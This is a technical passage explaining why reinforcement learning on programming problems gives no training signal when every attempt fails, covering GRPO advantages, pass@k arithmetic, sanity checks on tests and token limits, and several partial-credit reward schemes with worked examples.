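# Training language models on programming problems they cannot yet solve: partial test credit, hints and subgoals

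## Why a problem that is never solved gives no training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try things, scoring each try, and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Programming problems suit this method because a computer can score each try by running the program the language model wrote and checking its output, so nobody has to read the code.

The common way to train a language model on programming problems uses differences between the scores of its attempts at each problem. If every attempt fails, all the scores are zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This is a drawback because developers most want a model to learn from the problems it cannot yet solve.

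### How a computer scores a program

A contest problem has a statement, limits on running time and memory, and a set of tests. For example, a problem might ask for the largest sum of consecutive entries in a list of up to 200,000 numbers, with a time limit of one second. Each test pairs an input with the correct output. A scoring program, usually called a judge, runs the submitted program on each input and compares its output with the correct one.

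The judge then returns a single verdict. *AutoCode* (2025), a paper on writing contest problems with language models, lists the usual ones: accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded and runtime error. Only "accepted" counts as success, and a program must pass every test to get it. For example, a program that solves the list problem by trying every possible start and end point gives the right answer on short lists. On the longest, it has to try about 20 billion combinations and exceeds the time limit.

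Contestants see a few of the tests as examples. The rest are private, and a program solves the problem only if it passes all the private ones (*RefineRL*, 2026). Private tests are hidden from whoever writes the program, but the training procedure can still use them to compute the reward. They therefore differ from held-out tests, which are never used to compute it.

The number of tests per problem varies a good deal. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 101 in one widely used collection, CodeContests, and only 10 in another, TACO. No finite set of tests proves a program correct, so a full pass (passing every test of the problem) is a stand-in for correctness, and a poor one when there are few tests. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) excluded training problems with fewer than five tests for this reason. Developers also have to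 check the judge itself. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) required known correct solutions to get the expected score and known wrong ones to fail, and dropped problems that consistently took more than 300 seconds to judge.

The simplest way to turn a verdict into a number is the binary reward, which is 1 for a full pass and 0 for anything else. The slow but otherwise correct program above and a program that does not compile both get 0.

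### Rollouts, groups and advantages

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so it will usually write two different programs if given the same problem twice. A rollout is one complete attempt, including any reasoning the model writes before the program. The rollouts sampled for the same problem in one training step form a group. Ficek and colleagues trained a model on 2,847 contest problems. At each step they took 64 problems and sampled 16 rollouts for each, 1,024 in all. A single rollout could run to 255,000 tokens.

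Their training method was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model alongside the first, often of similar size, to estimate how much reward to expect. That estimate is the yardstick for deciding whether an attempt went well. GRPO does away with the second model and uses the average reward of the group instead. A rollout's advantage is its distance from that average:

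A_i = (r_i − m) / s

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, m is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Some versions leave out the division by s. Wang and colleagues do so because, they argue, dividing by s introduces a bias that depends on the problem's difficulty.

The advantages then decide how the model's parameters change. Leaving out some safeguards, the update for one problem points in the direction

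(1/G) × [A_1 ∇log π(y_1 | x) + … + A_G ∇log π(y_G | x)]

where x is the problem, G is the number of rollouts in the group, y_i is rollout i, and π(y_i | x) is the probability that the model gives to writing that rollout. The symbol ∇ (the gradient) stands for the change in parameters that would raise the quantity after it fastest. So a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely, a rollout with a negative advantage becomes less likely, and a rollout with an advantage of zero drops out of the sum. Every token of a rollout carries the same advantage. Nothing in the update marks which line of a program made it work.

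(The safeguards are a cap on how strongly one step can act on a rollout and, in some versions, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty can move parameters even when every advantage is zero, but it carries no information about how to solve the problem.)

### A group of 16, worked by hand

Say that one rollout out of 16 is a full pass. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, which is about +3.87. Each of the 15 failures gets (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242, about −0.26. The update pushes hard towards the one program that worked and leans slightly away from each of the others. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation with 15 in place of 16 in the denominator, which gives +3.75 and −0.25.)

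If all 16 rollouts fail, the mean reward is 0 and every rollout's reward equals the mean. The standard deviation is also 0, so computing the advantages would mean dividing zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by either setting the advantages to zero or adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which also makes them zero. The problem therefore contributes nothing to the update, even though generating and scoring the 16 programs took computation.

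Penalizing failure more heavily does not help, because subtracting the mean cancels any reward that all the attempts share. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for code, describes a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and −1 for an incorrect one. When every attempt fails, the mean is −1, and each attempt's difference from the mean is −1 − (−1), which is again zero.

If all 16 attempts in a group pass every test, their advantages are also all zero, so this too counts as a zero-signal group. *I-SDPO* (2026) points out that such a group does not represent a failure to find a solution. The table gives the advantages for several possible outcomes.

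| Full passes out of 16 | Advantage of each full pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum of positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

### The chance of getting a mixed group

With a binary reward, then, a problem contributes to training only when its group holds both successes and failures. How often that happens depends on the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt, p. If the attempts are independent, all G of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. What remains is the probability of a mixed group, which Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, write as

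1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of 16 it comes to:

| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.997% |
| 0.05 | 56% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% |

The chance that a group produces an update falls steeply when the solve rate p is low. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, more than half of its groups produce an update. At one time in a thousand, only about one group in 63 does, so roughly a thousand programs must be judged for each update. When p is very small, the chance is close to G × p, so doubling the group size G roughly doubles it. But if p is exactly 0, no group size or method of choosing problems will produce an update.

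The standard measure of what a model can achieve in several tries, pass@k, uses the same arithmetic. It is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is a full pass, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the problem with p = 0.001, pass@16 is 1.6% and pass@128 is about 12%. Hübotter and colleagues treat a model's pass@k as a rough indicator of its performance ceiling. From here on, a hard problem is one whose pass@k stays near zero even for a large k such as 128.

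Nobody knows p, so pass@k has to come from a sample. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, give the usual estimator. Generate n programs, count the number c that pass every test, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible picks of k programs that contain no success. With one success among 16 programs, pass@8 comes out at exactly one half, since a random pick of 8 includes the good program half the time. Plugging the observed rate of 1/16 into 1 − (1 − p)^8 would give only 40%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

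### Why problems near 50% success produce the largest updates

A mixed group is necessary, but some mixed groups are more useful than others. In the first table, the positive advantages add up to 8 when half the rollouts pass and to less than 4 when only one does. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, show how this affects the size of the update. They assume that all the successful rollouts pull the parameters in roughly one direction and all the failures in roughly another. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the update is then the difference between the two directions, multiplied by the sum of the positive advantages and divided by G. The sum of the positive advantages is at most G/2, and under a binary reward it reaches that maximum only when exactly half the rollouts succeed.

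The variance of the reward, p(1 − p), measures how uncertain the outcome of an attempt is. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.05 at p = 0.05, and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. A group in which half the programs pass has many passing and failing examples to compare. Such groups contribute even more in versions of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation, where a group with 8 passes out of 16 has more than four times the total absolute advantage of a group with one pass.

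A rare success is still useful, because a lone full pass gets the largest individual push in the table. Kim and colleagues also argue for keeping difficult problems that the model occasionally solves, since a problem tends to move from unsolved, through the 50% region, to solved as training goes on. Their method postpones problems with a measured success rate below 12.5% and skips those above 75%, so the range it trains on extends closer to 0% than to 100%. A problem at p = 0 has no successes to learn from, so its p can rise only if training on other problems happens to raise it.

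When the rewards in a group differ, the model can learn from them, but even a large update may not improve it. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, tested a method that steers training towards mathematics problems of middling difficulty, with ten different ways of dividing up the rollouts. The method removed between 55% and 96% of the zero-signal groups, but the share it removed had no correlation with how much accuracy improved over ordinary sampling (r ≈ 0.00, though with only ten points the 95% interval runs from −0.63 to +0.63).

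### How common zero-signal groups are

In some training runs on code, most groups of rollouts produce no update because every rollout in the group receives the same reward. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 7,400 programming problems with ten rollouts per problem. A rollout could include up to four successive programs, and the model received the test results after each one. Under the binary reward, typically between 60% and 70% of groups produced no update.

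That figure counts groups where everything passed as well as groups where everything failed, so it isn't the share of problems that are too difficult. The proportions of the two can vary widely. In Koyluoglu's results on code with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, 63% of groups had no signal when each group had eight rollouts, and 72% when it had four. Before training, the model tried each of the 9,225 problems eight times. It solved 4,632 of them every time and 1,631 of them never, so about three quarters of the problems that gave identical results were too easy. On a collection of mathematics problems, by contrast, the same model never solved 34% and always solved 17%.

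A model can fail a problem eight times and still be able to solve it. If it has a 5% chance per attempt, it will fail eight times in a row about two times in three. The model could probably have solved some of those 1,631 problems with more attempts.

Still, the all-failure groups seem to matter. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared many checkpoints of two GRPO variants and found that relative performance was lower when every rollout failed on a larger share of problems (r = −0.86). The correlation doesn't establish cause, since a weaker model will fail more problems whatever the reason for its weakness. Ficek and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on contest problems raised the score only slightly, from 46.7% to 48.5% of the available points on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. They suspect that the need for mixed groups limited the gain, as did a strong starting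 model and very long rollouts that earn a single reward at the end.

### Three ways to make the rewards differ

Sampling more rollouts or choosing problems more cleverly makes better use of successes the model can already produce. Xia and colleagues note that such strategies cannot create a signal where the chance of success is effectively zero. To get a signal from those problems, the reward, the prompt or the task has to change.

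Partial credit changes the reward. In its simplest form, the reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a program that handles the short lists scores higher than one that does not compile. Hints change the prompt by adding part of a known solution or a piece of advice during training, but the program must still pass every test to earn the reward. Subgoals change the task by replacing a problem the model never solves with smaller ones that it sometimes solves and that a computer can check separately.

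Partial credit, hints and subgoals can each turn a group of rollouts that all get zero reward into one where some score better than others, and GRPO will then reinforce the better ones. But each remedy also changes what counts as better, so it should be judged by what it rewards. With the binary reward and the original problem, the model gets reward only by passing every test unaided. With partial credit, it can get reward by passing just the easy tests. With a hint, it can get reward by finishing work that someone else began, and with subgoals, by completing a piece that may or may not lead to a full solution.

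## First checks: is the problem out of reach, and do simpler remedies work?

When a model's attempts at a problem all score zero, simpler explanations are worth ruling out before trying any of these remedies. The tests may be faulty, or the model may be reaching its length limit before it finishes its program. The model may also solve the problem once in a few hundred attempts, and ordinary training can sometimes build on those rare successes.

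### Does a known solution pass the tests?

Some problems are impossible only because of a mistake in the tests. For example, a problem may allow several correct answers while a test accepts just one. To catch such mistakes, a developer can run the reference solution (a known correct one) through the same judge that will compute the reward. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a 7-billion-parameter model, dropped every programming problem whose reference solution failed any test. It also dropped problems without a reference solution if stronger models passed none of the tests in 16 attempts. This second filter may also remove sound problems that are too hard for the stronger models.

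Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied a similar check to mathematics problems in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*. The automatic checker accepted the reference solution for 64,000 of 94,000 problems, and they discarded the rest, about a third.

The reference solution should also meet the time limit in the language the model writes. A C++ program may finish well within a second while the same algorithm in Python does not. A pass shows only that the tests accept one correct program, and weak tests also accept incorrect programs.

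### Is the output limit cutting attempts short?

Developers cap the number of tokens in a rollout to save computation. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the cap, it has not written a program, so it gets zero, just as if its idea had been wrong. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) warn that a short cap can make easy problems look hard in *POPE*, a study of hard mathematics problems. They found that such problems often pose no real difficulty in training, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning.

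*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training run on code in which between 11% and 28% of rollouts hit a limit of 64,000 tokens during the first 23 steps. The developers then doubled the limit, and the share fell below 0.1%. The average reward began to climb again, and ten steps later the score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, peaked at 75.9%. But most of the 7.3-point gain from this stage of training had come under the old limit.

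The right token limit depends on the model. *RefineRL* allowed 32,768 tokens for one model with 4 billion parameters and 65,536 for a later version of it. A simple test is to count how many failed rollouts ended at the limit, then rerun some of those problems with the limit doubled.

If a higher limit takes too much compute, training can ignore truncated rollouts by setting their advantages to zero. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) compares several ways of doing this on code. When training ignored all truncated rollouts, performance rose quickly and then declined. Ignoring only those that met further conditions, such as not being repetitive, made training more stable and final performance higher. Either way, the model avoids a penalty for long reasoning but still gets no successful program to learn from.

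### How many failures make a problem hard?

To find problems with a pass@k near zero, Qu and colleagues sampled 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens at each problem and kept only the problems on which all 128 failed. This is a good working definition of "out of reach", but whether a problem meets it depends on the model and the output limit, so the developer has to measure again if either changes.

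A run of 128 failures does not show that the model can never succeed. Suppose its chance of success in one attempt, p, is 0.001. The number of attempts n that gives a 95% chance of at least one success satisfies

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So it takes about 3,000 rollouts, or roughly 3/p in general. That is as many as Ficek and colleagues used in three whole training steps, and it is for a single problem. (Sampling can stop at the first success, so the cost is much lower for problems that turn out to be solvable.)

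If every attempt has failed, the same calculation also gives the largest p that the failures do not rule out at the 95% level.

| Failures in a row | Largest p not ruled out | Chance of a mixed group of 16 at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 99.7% |
| 16 | 17% | 95% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Eight or 16 failures are too few to call a problem hard. Even after 128, ordinary training might still get a usable group fairly often. Qu and colleagues selected hard problems on which the starting model had failed all 128 attempts. When they then measured the same model on the set, it solved 0.57% of attempts on average. A model with exactly that success rate on a problem would fail 128 times in a row almost half the time.

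### Sampling more, or skipping the failures

The most direct remedy is a larger group. At p = 0.001, a group of 512 contains a success about 40% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a group of 16, but takes 32 times as much compute.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested groups of up to 2,048 rollouts on mathematics problems, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The best group size grew with the computing budget and then levelled off. On problems that the model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best size levelled off sooner, and groups of 512 gave a lower final score than smaller ones. They attribute this to very large groups using most of their rollouts on problems that still yield nothing, when the same computation could go towards more updates on problems within reach.

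They also trained on problems with no success in 128 attempts. Larger groups of rollouts increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in four tries. But the share it solved on all four tries was highest with groups of 64, and the average score fell when groups grew very large. So extra rollouts find new solutions but make the model somewhat less reliable.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports final LiveCodeBench scores of 15.6%, 15.3% and 15.4% for groups of 8, 12 and 16 attempts. Larger groups did not raise the score, but this range of sizes is too narrow to show much about problems that need hundreds of attempts.

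The opposite approach is dynamic sampling. The trainer samples more problems than it needs, throws out every group whose rollouts all failed or all passed, and fills the batch with the rest, so that every group in the batch contributes to the update. *MiMo* used this method for mathematics and code. It makes the updates steadier but does nothing for hard problems, because it throws out their groups. Liao and colleagues point out that it biases training towards easier problems.

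Dynamic sampling also has trouble with easy problems. As the model in *MiMo* improved, the trainer had to discard more and more groups in which every attempt was correct before it could fill a batch. Removing the solved problems made training unstable, so the team kept them in a separate pool and drew from it 10% of the time.

### Encouraging more varied attempts

If the model keeps failing in the same way, it might help to make its attempts more varied. Qu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters, on their hard mathematics problems. None made more of the problems solvable than ordinary training did.

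An entropy bonus rewards the model for high entropy, which means spreading probability over many possible next tokens. With the bonus, the share of problems with no success in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training. Entropy rose out of control early on, and the model never recovered. Cheng and colleagues saw similar instability on hard problems with a different model. On easy problems, where the risk is instead that the model settles on one way of answering too soon, they got the best results by combining an entropy bonus with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

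GRPO normally uses clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability up further once it has risen by a set factor, say 1.2. A token at 1% can then rise to only about 1.2%, which is slow if it belongs to a rare success. Qu and colleagues loosened the clipping by raising this limit so that rare successes would count for more, but entropy grew here too and solvability did not improve. They argue that one or a few steps are too few for the model to learn the whole successful rollout. Instead, they say, the update mostly boosts words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which signal a change of direction, and the model's later attempts become more random.

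The third method rewards pass@k directly. Instead of asking whether each rollout succeeds, it asks whether a set of k rollouts contains a success, which gives the model less reason to concentrate on one safe approach. Qu and colleagues used a version that gives each rollout in a group of n, with c successes, the reward

k/n for a success

(k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)] for a failure

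where C counts combinations, as in the pass@k estimator. Take a group of eight with one success and k = 4. The success gets 0.5 and each failure gets 0.21, because a failed rollout shares in the credit for any set that includes the success. With no successes, the formula gives every rollout zero, so the method cannot start learning on a problem the model never solves. Where successes are merely rare, failures now earn 43% as much as the success, which blurs the distinction the model needs to learn. In the experiments, raising k lowered both the average score and the share of hard problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

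### Mixing in easier problems

Skills learned on easier problems might carry over to hard ones. Qu and colleagues tested this by adding easy problems, which the model solved about 30% of the time, to 256 hard ones. The table gives their results as percentages. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions that the model did not train on.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
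|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 | 29.06 |
| Hard only | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 | 37.19 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 |

Ordinary training on only the hard problems, with no help, raised pass@1 from 0.57% to 13.55%. Any remedy for hard problems should therefore be compared with this training, not just the starting model. However, the gain was on problems the model had trained on, and its competition scores barely changed.

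Adding easy problems had the reverse effect. It raised the competition scores but made the model do worse on the hard problems.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency for training to keep improving the model on problems that already earn some reward while progress on the others stalls. Because all problems share the same parameters, the large updates that an easy problem produces from the start also change how the model approaches the rest. A hard problem produces no updates at first, so it can't counteract changes that make it harder to solve.

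They isolated the effect by training on just two problems. When they trained on the hard problem alone, the reward stayed at zero until a lucky success, after which the model learned quickly. They then added an easy problem on an unrelated subject. The model soon mastered the easy problem, but learned the hard one much more slowly than when trained on it alone. A related problem that was just as easy for the starting model interfered far less. (The paper's main text reports that it slightly sped up learning on the hard problem, but a figure caption reports a slowdown.) The only addition that clearly helped was a version of the hard problem that included the start of its solution.

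With a fixed number of rollouts, adding 1,000 easy problems leaves fewer rollouts for the hard ones, and that alone could lower the scores in the table. Having fewer rollouts can't explain the difference between related and unrelated easy problems in the two-problem experiment, because both take up the same share of training. But that experiment used only one pair of problems, picked to show the effect.

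Other work in mathematics suggests that the damage can be smaller. Cheng and colleagues, a group that includes all five *POPE* authors, trained on problems the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Replacing half of these with easy problems only slightly reduced performance on hard ones. The easy problems also largely prevented the model from forgetting how to solve easy problems, which happened when it trained on hard problems alone. Adding very easy problems did not help, and sometimes hurt. Larger groups spread progress more evenly across problems, so interference may depend partly on group size.

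Liao and colleagues trained on problems of widely varying difficulty. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had no correct attempt on 21.8% of the problems before training, but only 1.3% had none over a full run of ordinary GRPO. For the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share fell only from 56.9% to 40.2%. When they trained the Qwen model on 4,500 never-solved problems alone, with 32 rollouts each, its average benchmark score rose slightly and then declined. They suspect that it overfitted to the few problems it could solve. The token limit in that experiment was only 2,048, so the model might have solved some of the others with a higher limit.

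### Does the same happen with code?

Qu and colleagues experimented only on mathematics. The closest test on code is in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B Base with a binary reward on sets of 3,036 generated programming problems that were all easy, all medium or all hard, and on an even mixture of the three.

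Their results support the idea of interference. In the mixture, the easy problems dominated, and mixing difficulty levels throughout training reduced the gains. *LEAP* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in training models to write programs for graphics processors. When the model could debug its programs over several turns, a disproportionate share of the useful training signal came from easier problems. *LEAP* therefore stops giving those problems extra debugging turns.

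But when Sancaktar and colleagues trained a model only on hard problems, training was much slower and the model scored lower on LiveCodeBench than after training on easy or medium problems. Medium problems gave the best balance of speed and performance, including on the harder parts of the benchmark. The findings conflict less than they seem to, since Qu and colleagues' model also did worse on unseen competitions after training on hard problems alone than after training on a mixture. Training only on hard problems may be the best way to get a model to solve them but a poor way to improve it in general.

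The two studies also define "hard" differently. For Sancaktar and colleagues, hard problems were those that GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model than the one they trained, solved 5% to 16% of the time. The smaller model's success rate may have been far lower, though probably not zero on all of them, since it did learn something.

The order of the training problems also mattered. Starting with easy problems and moving to hard ones gave quick progress but weaker results on harder test problems. Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones was more balanced. When training started with hard problems, results varied much more between three runs that differed only in random seed, because early progress depended on a few lucky successes. A single run on hard problems is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works or fails.

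## Ways to score a program that passes only some of its tests

If a model still never solves a problem after these checks, the easiest remedy is to change the reward. Running a program on 20 tests gives 20 results, but a binary reward records only whether the program passed all of them. Partial credit also uses the individual results. There are many ways to compute it, and they differ in which failed programs get the highest scores.

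One example can serve for all of them. Take the earlier problem of finding the largest sum of consecutive entries in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. Suppose it has 20 tests, 12 with short lists and then 8 with long ones, and that the model writes three programs:

- Program A tries every possible start and end point. It passes the 12 short tests and exceeds the time limit on the 8 long ones.
- Program B has the right algorithm and a bug. It goes through the list once, keeping two numbers: the best sum that ends at the current entry, and the largest such sum so far. At the end it prints the first number instead of the second. That is correct only if the best stretch happens to end at the last entry, which is so in test 1 and in no other.
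- Program C is program B with the right number printed. It passes all 20 tests.

Changing one word turns B into C. To fix A, the model would have to replace the whole algorithm.

### The pass rate

The binary reward gives A and B 0 and C 1. If a program passes k of T tests, the pass-rate reward is

R = k / T

so A gets 12/20 = 0.6, B gets 1/20 = 0.05 and C gets 1.

Partial credit adds information because programs often pass some of a problem's tests and fail others. Li and colleagues examined the rewards in a training run that used the pass rate. Excluding groups in which every program scored the same, 47.2% of programs got a reward strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of the groups contained at least three different rewards.

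Now suppose a group consists of two copies of A and two of B. Under the binary reward this is a zero-signal group. Under the pass rate, the mean is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.325, and the advantages are

A: 0.6 − 0.325 = +0.275

B: 0.05 − 0.325 = −0.275

The update makes brute force more likely and the right algorithm less likely. Versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation, which is also 0.275 here, give advantages of +1 and −1.

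Li and colleagues report a real case of this kind. The problem was to replace each entry of a matrix with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the entries into a single enormous integer and divided it by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program in the group was closer to a correct solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so scoring by pass rate ranked the first program higher.

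### Credit for compiling, running and printing

Some schemes also give credit for steps that come before a correct answer. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, an early system for training language models on test results, used four levels:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Crashes when run | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

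Here a program earns partial credit for running, but not for passing more tests. A and B both get −0.3 (counting A's timeouts as failed tests), so a group of A, A, B, B gives no training signal, as under the binary reward.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, extended the ladder to include printing and passing individual tests. They had examined the failures of several open models on contest problems and found that about 60% printed the wrong output and about 25% printed nothing at all. Some of these silent programs read the input and worked out the answer, but had no print statement. The pass rate gives such a program 0, the same as one with a syntax error. Their ladder separates them:

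| Stage reached | Reward |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without crashing | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

A gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 and B gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62. (In the full method this score makes up 60% of the reward. The other 40% comes from a tool that scans the program for insecure code.)

The ladder narrows the gap between A and B from 0.55 to 0.22, but under standard GRPO this makes no difference. When every program in a group runs and prints something, the ladder multiplies each pass rate by 0.4 and adds 0.6. Subtracting the mean removes the 0.6, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.4, which leaves exactly the advantages that the pass rate would give. (Sijwali and Saha trained with PPO, where the cancellation is not exact.)

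Credit for early steps such as compiling only helps a model whose programs often fail at them. Sijwali and Saha started with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that wrote valid Python for only 45% of 20 problems, even after training on example solutions. Newer models rarely write invalid code. Of the 2,811 failed programs that *RefineRL* collected from Qwen3-4B, 2,127 gave a wrong answer, 377 crashed, 307 ran out of time and none failed to compile.

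### Counting tests up to the first failure

*RefineRL* runs the tests in a fixed order and counts only the passes before the first failure. If k* is that number, the linear version of the reward is

R = k* / T

and the version its developers chose is

R = (k* / T)²

A passes the first 12 tests and B only the first, so the linear version gives them 0.6 and 0.05, the same as their pass rates. Squaring these scores gives 0.36 and 0.0025.

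Under the squared reward, each test is worth more than the one before. Passing the first adds 1/400, or 0.0025. Passing the twentieth, after the other 19, adds (400 − 361)/400, or 0.0975, which is 39 times as much. The 8 long tests together are worth 0.64. The developers chose squaring to discourage the model from collecting easy credit on the early tests and to push it towards a complete solution. Both versions also let the judge stop at the first failure.

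Both versions depend on the order of the tests. Suppose a fourth program, D, is correct except that it starts its record of the largest sum at zero, so it fails on a list of negative numbers, where the answer should be negative. If that list is test 3, D passes 19 of the 20 tests but gets 2/20 = 0.1 under the linear version and 0.01 under the squared one, where brute-force program A gets 0.36. If the list were test 20, D would get 0.90 under the squared version. The scheme therefore suits problems whose tests run from easy to hard, and it treats a mistake on an early special case almost as a total failure.

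### Groups of tests, as in an olympiad

Human contests have their own forms of partial credit. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, or IOI, each task is worth 100 points, divided among several subtasks, and each subtask has its own set of tests. Under the 2026 rules, a program's score on a subtask is normally the minimum of its scores on the tests in it. One timeout counts as 0 on that test and so brings the whole subtask to 0. The task score is the sum over the subtasks. (Contestants may submit several programs and keep their best score on each subtask, whereas in training each rollout is scored by itself.)

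When a subtask's score is the minimum over its tests, a 10-point subtask is worth 10 points whether it has three tests or 50, and a program can't earn points by passing only most of them.

Ordinary training problems come without subtasks, so *MiMo* describes a way of building them from statistics. Its developers had several models attempt each problem many times, computed the share of programs that passed each test, and clustered the tests into difficulty levels by that share. They then tried two rules for awarding a level's points:

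- Under the strict rule, a program gets the points for a level only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier levels.
- Under the soft rule, the points for a level are divided equally among its tests, and the program gets the share of each test it passes.

In the example, many of the sampled programs would probably be brute force, so the short tests would form an easy level and the long tests a hard one. If the easy level is worth 0.4 and the hard level 0.6, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0 under the strict rule. Under the soft rule, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.4/12, or about 0.033.

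The two rules barely differ here, but they score program D very differently. D passes 11 of the 12 short tests and all 8 long ones, so the soft rule gives it 0.4 × 11/12 + 0.6 = 0.97. The strict rule gives it 0, because one failure in the easy level also cancels the hard level. IOI scoring is less severe and would give D 0.6, because a program can earn the points for one subtask without earning those for another. Under both the strict rule and *RefineRL*'s count, an early mistake cancels the credit for everything after it.

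A weighted pass rate is similar to the soft rule but simpler. Each test has a weight, and the reward is the total weight of the passed tests divided by the total weight of all tests. Li and colleagues tested a version with easy, medium and hard tests. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to other programming tasks with weights of 1, 2 and 3. If each short test had weight 1 and each long test had weight 3, A would get 12/36, or 0.33, and B would get 1/36, or 0.03.

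Developers can also set weights without running any models. *X-Coder* (2026) sorts a problem's tests by input file size and gives the smallest quarter a weight of 1, the next quarter 2, the next 3 and the largest 4. It also describes weighting tests by type, with 1 for ordinary cases, 2 for complex ones, 3 for boundary cases and 4 for stress tests. *X-Coder* used the size weights to produce synthetic training data, but they would work equally well in a reward. If the 20 tests are ordered from smallest to largest, the total weight is 50, and A earns 21 and B earns 1, for scores of 0.42 and 0.02. File size is an easy way to estimate difficulty, but it gives a low weight to D's short list of negative numbers, the kind of test that catches a subtle mistake.

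### How easy tests outweigh hard ones by number

Giving hard tests larger weights may not be enough if easy tests far outnumber them. Wang and colleagues call this problem cardinality bias (cardinality is the number of items in a set), and it results from how GRPO computes advantages.

Start with any reward that adds up the weights of the passed tests:

r_i = w_1 p_i1 + w_2 p_i2 + … + w_T p_iT

Here p_ij is 1 if program i passes test j and 0 if it fails. Setting every weight to 1/T gives the pass rate.

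Averaged over the group, test j contributes its weight multiplied by the share of programs that pass it. Call that share ρ_j. The mean is

m = w_1 ρ_1 + w_2 ρ_2 + … + w_T ρ_T

In the group A, A, B, B, every program passes test 1, half pass tests 2 to 12, and none pass the rest. With each test weighted 1/20, the mean score is (1 + 11 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.325, as before.

Next, collect the tests that have the same pass rate ρ. If there are N(ρ) of them, with average weight w(ρ), they contribute

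N(ρ) × w(ρ) × ρ

to the mean. Easy tests have a high ρ and, usually, a high N(ρ). A developer can make w(ρ) small for them, but their number may more than make up for it.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of programs, and one hard test passed by 20%. They weight each test by exp(−2ρ), where ρ is its pass rate, which gives 0.15 for an easy test and 0.67 for the hard one. A program that passes 90 easy tests and the hard one gets a reward of 14.17. The group's mean is 14.38, so the program's advantage is −0.21. Training therefore makes the program less likely, even though it passed the test that most programs fail.

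Subtracting the mean from the reward one test at a time shows where the −0.21 comes from:

A_i = w_1 (p_i1 − ρ_1) + … + w_T (p_iT − ρ_T)

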